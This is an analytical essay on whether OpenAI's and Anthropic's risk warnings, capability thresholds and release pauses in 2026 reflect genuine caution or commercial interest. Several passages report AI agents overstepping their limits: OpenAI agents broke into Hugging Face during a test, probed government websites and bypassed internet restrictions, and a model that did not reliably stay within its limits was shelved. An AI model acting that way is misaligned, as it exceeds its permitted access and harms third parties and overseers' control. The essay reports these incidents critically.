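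The timing of Anthropic's change to its AI research threshold invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026, the company conceded that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research work, which was its next threshold. It said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, its new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one, a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams.

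However, Anthropic kept or extended much of its reporting when it dropped the old threshold. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It had already published a report on sabotage risk for its latest model, and the new policy requires broader risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on the risks its rivals pose to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

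Later revisions show that the old thresholds were hard to apply. Anthropic has redefined "dramatic" acceleration of AI research twice since February and has admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much.

A vague threshold is a good reason to rewrite the threshold, but not to drop the promise to stop there. To justify dropping the promise, Anthropic relied on a forecast about its competitors that suited both its stated mission and its sales. Its remaining promises provide a way to test the collective-action explanation, which would look like an excuse if the company clearly led the field, crossed its research threshold and released the model without a strong safety argument.

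### How much doubt is enough

Precautionary classification shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a company's experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model exceeds a danger threshold. A precautionary rule would treat the model as exceeding it, while a "more likely than not" rule wouldn't. Companies rarely publish such probabilities or the level of doubt that would change their decision, so outsiders can't tell whether they apply the same rule each time.

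In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring itself to show that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, instead of waiting for the model to fail a fixed set of tests. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model under the existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the policy required the next level of safeguards. That month Anthropic activated those safeguards, known as ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

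Precaution is easier when the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had spent months building its ASL-3 protections, so it could classify Opus 4 at that level as a precaution and still release it. (It had also narrowed the requirement that month, so that the protections no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main weapons danger came from jailbreaks available to many users, not from stolen weights.) Where nobody has built the safeguards, the same caution could block a product's release. A company following its commercial interests would therefore readily classify a model as crossing a threshold when it already has the safeguards, and ask for stronger proof when it doesn't. This prediction partly held in one of the two most important decisions of 2026 and failed in the other.

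### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Claude Mythos 5 is the restricted version of a model that Anthropic released to the public as Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, "CB-1", but judged that it had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, "CB-2". The company called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

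Anthropic resolved its doubts differently at the two thresholds. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons, but still classified the model as over CB-1. When it had doubts about CB-2, it kept the model below that threshold. A "much less clear" judgement would also have been hard to reconcile with the 2025 requirement that a model be "sufficiently far away".

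The definition of CB-2 changed on 26 May, two weeks before the card appeared. The February wording covered models able to "significantly help threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can substitute for rare expertise, letting a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs complete work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

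In the card and the February wording, "significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean nearly the same thing. The revision lowered the bar for harm, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. Anthropic also seems to have required expert-level ability before it changed the text. In *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne summarizes the company's April assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and explains that a model would have to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team to reach CB-2. Although it looks as though Anthropic moved the threshold just as its model arrived, its stated reason for the May change, to track the threat better, is consistent with that earlier requirement.

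Even so, some of the evidence in the card points towards substitution. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a wiki summary, reports a tabletop study in which teams of generalist biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists. A tabletop exercise tests planning, so the study doesn't show whether the generalists could have made anything. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says that verdict depends on human-intensive evaluations, which outsiders would struggle to repeat.

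Anthropic gained less than one might think by staying below CB-2. It deployed protective measures for both kinds of weapon anyway, as gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* notes, and since February no weapons threshold has required it to delay a release. But crossing CB-2 would have required the company to publicly discuss whether it met its own recommended standard, which probably includes security against much stronger attackers. It might also have attracted government attention. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a laboratory concedes the main premise behind state control when it declares a model too consequential for an ordinary launch.

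Anthropic therefore had a modest interest in the answer it gave, and it published a sentence that damages its own case. I think the technical explanation is somewhat more likely, but dated drafts of the May revision could change that. If the people who reworded the threshold had already seen Mythos 5's biology results and knew that the old wording would cover the model, the new wording would look like a way to avoid that result.

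Fable 5's safeguards contain a clearer case of mixed motives. Besides biology and cyberattacks, Anthropic limited help with building advanced language models, although it judged Mythos 5 to be well below the threshold for automated research. In a system card passage quoted on Hacker News' *System Card* page, the company cites recent models' ability to accelerate their own development and notes that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Users could not see the restriction at first. Anthropic made it visible within 48 hours of a fierce reaction, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He suspects that Anthropic had both safety and competitive motives, and he considers the competitive one legitimate. Either motive would make the restriction attractive to a company, because it guards against runaway AI research by hindering competitors.

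### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

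OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes further delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra was only one cause of the delays. Another was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

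On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations received it first and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, while the strongest cyber functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers.

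Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August some Astra training and testing continued because it already met the new security requirements. OpenAI kept its rule if the list of controls in the August post counts as the specification, but probably broke it if the rule calls for a general standard written before the company needed it. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when it already had a candidate for that level, it was still promising to revise the framework.

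The company's descriptions of the threshold also vary. The framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in hardened critical systems. The September announcement refers to unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and to a model working "without a person guiding each step". The announcement's wording may just be plain English for a general audience, but it is looser and leaves unclear exactly what Astra had shown.

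OpenAI chose this designation even though it had no published safeguard standard for Critical models and the decision used computing power, caused delays and removed functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. These drawbacks make it unlikely that OpenAI chose the label purely for sales, although a reputation for dangerous power can also help a product.

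OpenAI showed most of its restraint in August, before it had confirmed that Astra reached its top threshold, Critical. By the time it formally designated the model Critical, it had already strengthened Astra's protections, and it went ahead with the launch within 48 hours. The early precautions slowed the company more than the designation did. They also let OpenAI work out what a Critical model required while it prepared to sell one. OpenAI may have been learning honestly about a problem nobody had faced before, or it may have shaped the standard to fit the launch. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether it dropped or weakened any safeguard to meet the September date.

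The Michael Dukakis Institute, which promotes a public registry of AI capabilities, credits OpenAI with disclosing "unusually well, including facts against its own interest". But it objects that OpenAI wrote the threshold, designed the scale and did the assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how the result compares with any other developer's.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirmed that the company was withholding a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review at each stage, from research to internal use to public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

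## Does calling a model dangerous serve the company that makes it?

A developer that withholds a model as too dangerous loses some sales, at least for a while. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic say the companies gain more than they lose, because a warning is also publicity. The argument dates to 2019, when OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a sentence or two with several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version. The company said it withheld the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. *Mythical monster* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and now the head of Anthropic, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.

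OpenAI wrote at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this could only be true of the smaller versions, since the full one had just come out. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but not that any had done so. No well-known disaster followed the full release, and far more powerful models have since gone on sale. Some of the harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 came with those later models instead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, lists mass disinformation among the problems linked to ChatGPT.

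OpenAI had no product on sale when it warned about GPT-2 in February 2019, but publicity could still help it attract investors. It set up a for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Nothing on the public record shows that the warning led to the investment.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was 16 years old, in a line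 of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of a machine.

According to the model's system card, Anthropic restricted the model because of its "large increase in capabilities." Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so this decision fell outside the company's formal scheme.

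Eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

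The announcement had a large effect. Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign" in a New York Times column, which Cal Newport discusses in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. Security specialists were calmer. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor and former White House adviser, said many of his colleagues thought the model was "pretty much what was expected". He called the announcement a public-relations success. The programmer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams a head start.

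Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to the timeline at mythos.one. Marcus took this as proof that the alarm had been a performance. He wrote that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous to release once Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on".

That is a bit unfair, because Fable 5 is a safeguarded version of the newer Mythos 5, not of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also said in April that it eventually wanted to sell models of this class widely, once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. But the April announcement did not prepare readers for how soon that would happen. Two months is a short time to build safeguards against something that could have "severe" consequences for economies and national security, and outsiders could not check whether the safeguards were good enough. The US government evidently had doubts, since it barred foreigners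 from using Fable 5 the same month.

### Four accusations

People who say that such warnings serve the company mean at least four different things:

1. *Advertising.* Danger shows power, and a buyer who hears that a model can break into any operating system will assume it can also handle invoices. Marcus calls the routine "scare, hype, release" in Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*| and points out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement later founded Anthropic.
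2. *Capture.* Warnings invite rules that shut out rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for this purpose, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued along similar lines, according to Daily Sabah.
3. *Distraction.* Talk of future catastrophe draws attention from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this complaint to the Associated Press in an article carried as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. She pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, names job losses, surveillance and concentrated power.
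4. *Share offering.* Caution reassures investors before a company sells shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seem meant to win over investors. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers for an offering.

These accusations are partly in tension. Talk of danger works as advertising only if customers find danger exciting, whereas a show of caution helps a share offering only if it reassures investors. Marcus makes both accusations, and in June he described the companies' talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash. A company could try to look frightening to customers and responsible to investors, but anyone who accuses it of both should expect to find it sending the two groups different messages.

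Rolfes also makes his own version of the capture charge, saying that the leading companies are creating a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, chipmakers and cloud providers. They could do this without the state's help, but the strategy Sacks alleges needs that help and has not worked so far, because President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax". Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, adds that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that centre and want to choose their own evaluators. Companies that wanted the state to keep out their competitors would presumably want a strong agency to do it. Showing capture also requires showing that policy moved towards the industry's interest, and a request that officials turned down does not show that.

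The accusers have interests too. Sacks invests in technology, and LeCun runs an AI company.

### Could outsiders check the Mythos claims?

If Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do, the charge of advertising becomes much stronger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised the most useful objection soon after the announcement. In comments in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she noted that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. She added that withholding the model looked like a public service but prevented experts from validating the claims. Ajder, another commentator in the article, disagreed and found the claims substantial.

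A false positive is a warning about code that has no flaw. In a hypothetical program with 10,000 functions, 100 contain a real flaw, and two tools each find 90 of them. One tool also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound functions, which makes 495 false positives, while the other flags 0.1%, or about 10.

| | Real flaws found | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless tool | 90 | 495 | 15% |
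| Careful tool | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Either company could truthfully announce that its tool found 90 unknown flaws. But an attacker or defender using the tool with more false alarms would need experts to work through 585 reports, so it would save much less labour. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, compares Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. Anthropic said that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time. As Schneier points out, this does not give the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output.

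Anthropic has since supplied part of the answer in a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which lists 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. These figures cover all Claude models, so they do not isolate Mythos Preview. The reviewed flaws are also not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to severe ones. Since only about one candidate in six has been reviewed, the share of real flaws among all the candidates could in principle be as low as 16%, if every unreviewed one were wrong, or as high as 99%, if every unreviewed one were real. The low end is hard to believe given the sample, but the figures do not provide the comparison with other tools that Khlaaf requested. Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact, and by November it knew of 629.

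Mythos had much less impressive results on curl, a code library that programmers have audited unusually heavily. It reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. According to Zaruko's *Mythos* (2026), the maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". This is limited evidence from one project, and other AI scanners had already checked the code, so perhaps little was left to find.

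### The simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

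AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts at each, the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 26% to 88% for the first simulation and 7% to 65% for the second. The improvement on the first simulation alone could be luck, but the successes on the second make a real improvement more likely.

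These results rule out the most cynical explanation, that Anthropic made up the ability. AISI, a government body with no financial stake in the company, watched the model carry out a long attack by itself. But AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, and the simulated network had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

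Booz Allen, a defence consultancy, tested models on a defended network, and only Claude Mythos completed the test. Booz Allen had deliberately given the models no supporting software, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that adding some removed the differences between them. If so, withholding one model improves safety less than the raw scores suggest.

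Anthropic warned of a leap in capability, so it also matters how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, and its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests into one index. It found that the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who thought the two models were equal were looking at scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

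Most of those tests measure the ability to *exploit* a flaw that is already known. Epoch AI was less sure about *finding* flaws. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a lot of money and attention to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went further in *The AI Security Landscape*, saying that the latest models reflect long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. The industry would be unlikely to publish that conclusion if it depended on alarming announcements.

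The record is consistent with Anthropic having a strong model, describing its strengths mostly accurately, and choosing the most impressive examples. The warning could still have been marketing, since a true warning can sell a product, and may sell it better than a false one because customers can confirm it. Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, but investors would value a company more highly for building a much better model whether or not it had called the model dangerous. GPT-5.5 could serve as a comparison because it has fairly similar abilities and OpenAI launched it in the ordinary way. If business demand grew much faster for the model called dangerous, after allowing for price and quality, that would be some evidence for the charge that the warning was advertising.

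Marcus's other argument is that the world did not end. This works reasonably well for GPT-2, which OpenAI eventually released in full, but badly for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. The lack of a disaster could mean that the restrictions worked or that they were never needed.

### Did the companies believe it?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects all these stories about motive as "clearly false". His argument is about warnings of human extinction, which go further than Anthropic's claim about hacking.

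He begins with experts who do not work for the companies. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. By his account, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize with LeCun, have both begun warning the public. Others have given up large sums to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

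This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear in order to sell products, raise share prices or win favourable laws. Alexander overstates Hinton's independence, since Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. The reply also has no bearing on whether the fear distracts people from surveillance, because a professor with no shares can distract them as well as a chief executive can, and the distraction grows as more independent experts join in.

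Alexander's second reply is that the company leaders held these views before they had AI companies. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

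That makes it hard to believe that a share offering in 2026 produced the opinions, but it doesn't explain why the companies have voiced them more loudly this year. Within a few months, their models became more capable, their agents broke into other people's systems, and the companies prepared to sell shares, so the timing fits several explanations. The reply also weakens the charge of regulatory capture less than Alexander supposes. In the same 2015 post, Altman hoped for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He could believe in the danger and also want rules that favoured developers like himself, which would make him both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Alexander sees consistency in much the same history that Marcus sees as a seven-year sales routine.

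Alexander also claims that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The claim has some merit, because a company that calls its product dangerous may frighten off customers, feed public hostility and give officials a reason to step in, as Anthropic discovered with Fable 5. This weakens the advertising, capture and share-offering charges, since in each the company takes a large risk for an uncertain reward. It does less to weaken the distraction charge, because a company gives up very little by distracting people. Managers also sometimes choose bad plans. Ciaran Martin observed that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting calamity, so the plan may not have looked so bad in advance.

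Kokotajlo complicates both camps' arguments because he thinks that the danger is real and that the warnings still serve the companies. He fears catastrophe as much as anyone Alexander cites, yet he told the Associated Press that the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to anything. A company that merely finds it useful to call its models dangerous can do so as easily as one that believes it. A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating.

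Suppose that a pause costs a company *C* in lost sales and delay, earns it *R* in reputation, and prevents harm that the company values at *D*. It will pause if

*R* + *D* > *C*

A company that privately thinks the danger is imaginary will pause only if the good publicity is worth more than the pause costs. A pause therefore distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones only when it costs more than the publicity is worth.

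Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. The figures in this example are invented. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would issue a warning, hearing one should raise the observer's belief that the company is sincere from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If 60% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would halt training, seeing a halt should raise that belief from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%.

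Much of what the companies have said this year is closer to warning about AI than to halting its development. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide suspension of the most advanced AI development, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. According to *Daily Sabah*, that condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development "if necessary". At the time, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks.

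OpenAI later acted differently. After the training pauses in August, it stopped more work in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that OpenAI would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved outside tools. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), wrote that the company had then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, when the model did not reliably stay within its limits.

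Idle computing capacity is expensive, and so is lacking a flagship product when a company wants to show investors that it is growing. The pauses are therefore evidence against the idea that OpenAI treats danger only as advertising, and they do not fit easily with the share-offering charge. The strength of this evidence depends on *R*. Rolfes thinks investors currently reward caution. If he is right, *R* is large and even an insincere company might pause. OpenAI has not published what the pauses cost.

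*D* also includes the fact that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and probed government websites. Any company would want to prevent another incident like that, with its lawsuits and official inquiries, whether or not its managers worry about human extinction. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI thought it had lost some control over its agents, but only slight evidence about its views on larger catastrophes.

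Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. The company gave up two months of general sales and up to $100 million of free usage. But that figure is based on Anthropic's own prices, and serving the model costs the company less. The free usage also let some of the world's largest software buyers try a product that they would later pay for. Leaked material described the model as needing much more computing power than its predecessors, according to *mythos.one*, a weak source. If Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve the public in April, it gave up little by withholding the model. Records of its spare capacity that month would help show how much it sacrificed.

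How much the delay helps everyone else depends on how soon others catch up. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber ability. By July 2026 it had measured a smaller gap, though it warned that the smaller gap might not hold for the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Defenders who got the model in April therefore probably had some months before attackers could download something similar.

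### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The distraction charge can be true even if every warning is sincere. In Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*|, a group of philosophers set out the argument in steps. Talk of existential risk, meaning mainly the risk of human extinction, is supposed to have four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
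- it lets technology executives dominate public debate while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies frame that debate around the future
- it leads politicians to legislate for future systems

If it has these effects, the argument continues, then it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion does follow from the premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the link with investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and more investment could pay for work on present harms as well. They also point out that academics and civil-society groups have signed the same warnings as the executives. (One of the philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

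Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the argument on the public. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

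Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

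The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if the distraction charge were right about the public. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

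One result in the second study went the other way. People who had read the existential headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and about three of 69 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if there were no real effects. After correction for this, the drop just missed significance, with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.051. The third and largest study did not repeat it. That study found a rise of 0.11 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A large distracting effect from a single exposure is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

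Shoker and Whittaker could accept all of this, because their complaint is mostly about how companies, journalists and governments spend their time. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose which risks to discuss, while a person rating each risk on a separate scale does not. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

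The companies' danger lists mostly leave out discrimination and surveillance, which is consistent with that argument but also with the companies simply having looked for sudden disasters. A better test would count hearings, bills and research grants on present harms before and after a prominent warning, such as the Mythos announcement in April, and compare the change with that in countries where the warning got little coverage.

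## What do risk disclosures tell the public, and what do they leave out?

A company can believe all its warnings and still choose which facts to publish. AI companies' reports on dangerous capabilities meet few of the conditions behind economists' well-known argument that this choice should hardly matter. According to that argument, people will assume the worst about whatever a company withholds.

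### When silence gives a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. It assumes that a seller knows how good a product is, can prove it to buyers for free, and may keep quiet but cannot lie.

Suppose five developers each have one model, with danger scores of 1 (harmless), 2, 3, 4 and 5 (very dangerous). The public knows the five scores, but not which developer has which. If everyone keeps quiet, the public treats each model as a 3, the average. The models scoring 1 and 2 then look more dangerous than they are, so their developers publish. The silent models now average 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The last two average 4.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes, and everyone can work out that the remaining model is a 5. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it reveals every score without a law requiring disclosure.

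The process stops early if publishing harms the developer, perhaps by revealing its methods to rivals. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 0.7 points on this scale. The developer with a 4 would gain only 0.5 points by distinguishing itself from the developer with a 5, so both stay silent and the public can't tell them apart.

It also stops early if the public doesn't know whether a developer has the facts. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each score, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The five that haven't tested have nothing to publish, and their models average 3. If the tested developers with a 4 and a 5 also keep quiet, the seven models without published results average (15 + 9)/7, or about 3.4. Those two developers' models then look safer than they are, so neither developer has a reason to publish. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye worked out the general form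 of this result in 1985. It applies well to AI, because companies test unreleased models that outsiders may not know exist. A duty to publish all test results may not fix the problem. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed, also in 1985, that such a duty can discourage a seller from testing at all.

Proof is the hardest condition for AI companies to meet. Brundage and a large group of researchers (2026) conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. To repeat a weapons test, outsiders would need the model without its safeguards, qualified participants and a lot of time. They would also need to know which tools and how much computing time the developer gave the model, since both affect the score.

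Grossman and Milgrom's argument also holds only if everyone agrees on which news is bad. A high score for hacking alarms a regulator but may attract a customer who wants a capable model. If a company says nothing about a capability, it could be hiding a danger or a weakness, so the public doesn't know which worst case to assume.

People also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments published in 2021 by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, participants who received no report from a sender underestimated how bad the withheld news was, and senders with bad news profited by keeping quiet.

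### Reading one system card

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 is fairly candid but still leaves a lot unanswered. The company judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The table breaks that judgement into its parts, and its description of the test comes from jc-aiwiki's summary of the card.

| Part | What Anthropic reported | What it cannot establish alone |
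|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model is below CB-2, but the judgement is "much less clear" than for earlier models | The odds that the model is above CB-2 |
| Test | A tabletop study, in which teams of biologists planned work | Whether the plans would succeed in a laboratory |
| Comparison group | Teams of specialists, who did worse than generalists using the model | How much the model added, which requires generalists working without it |
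| Threshold | The model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | What test score would count as replacing one |

The generalists' success points towards CB-2, but Anthropic could reasonably discount it because few specialists are among the top few hundred in the world. The threshold has no number to compare with the score, so readers have to trust how the company weighed the evidence.

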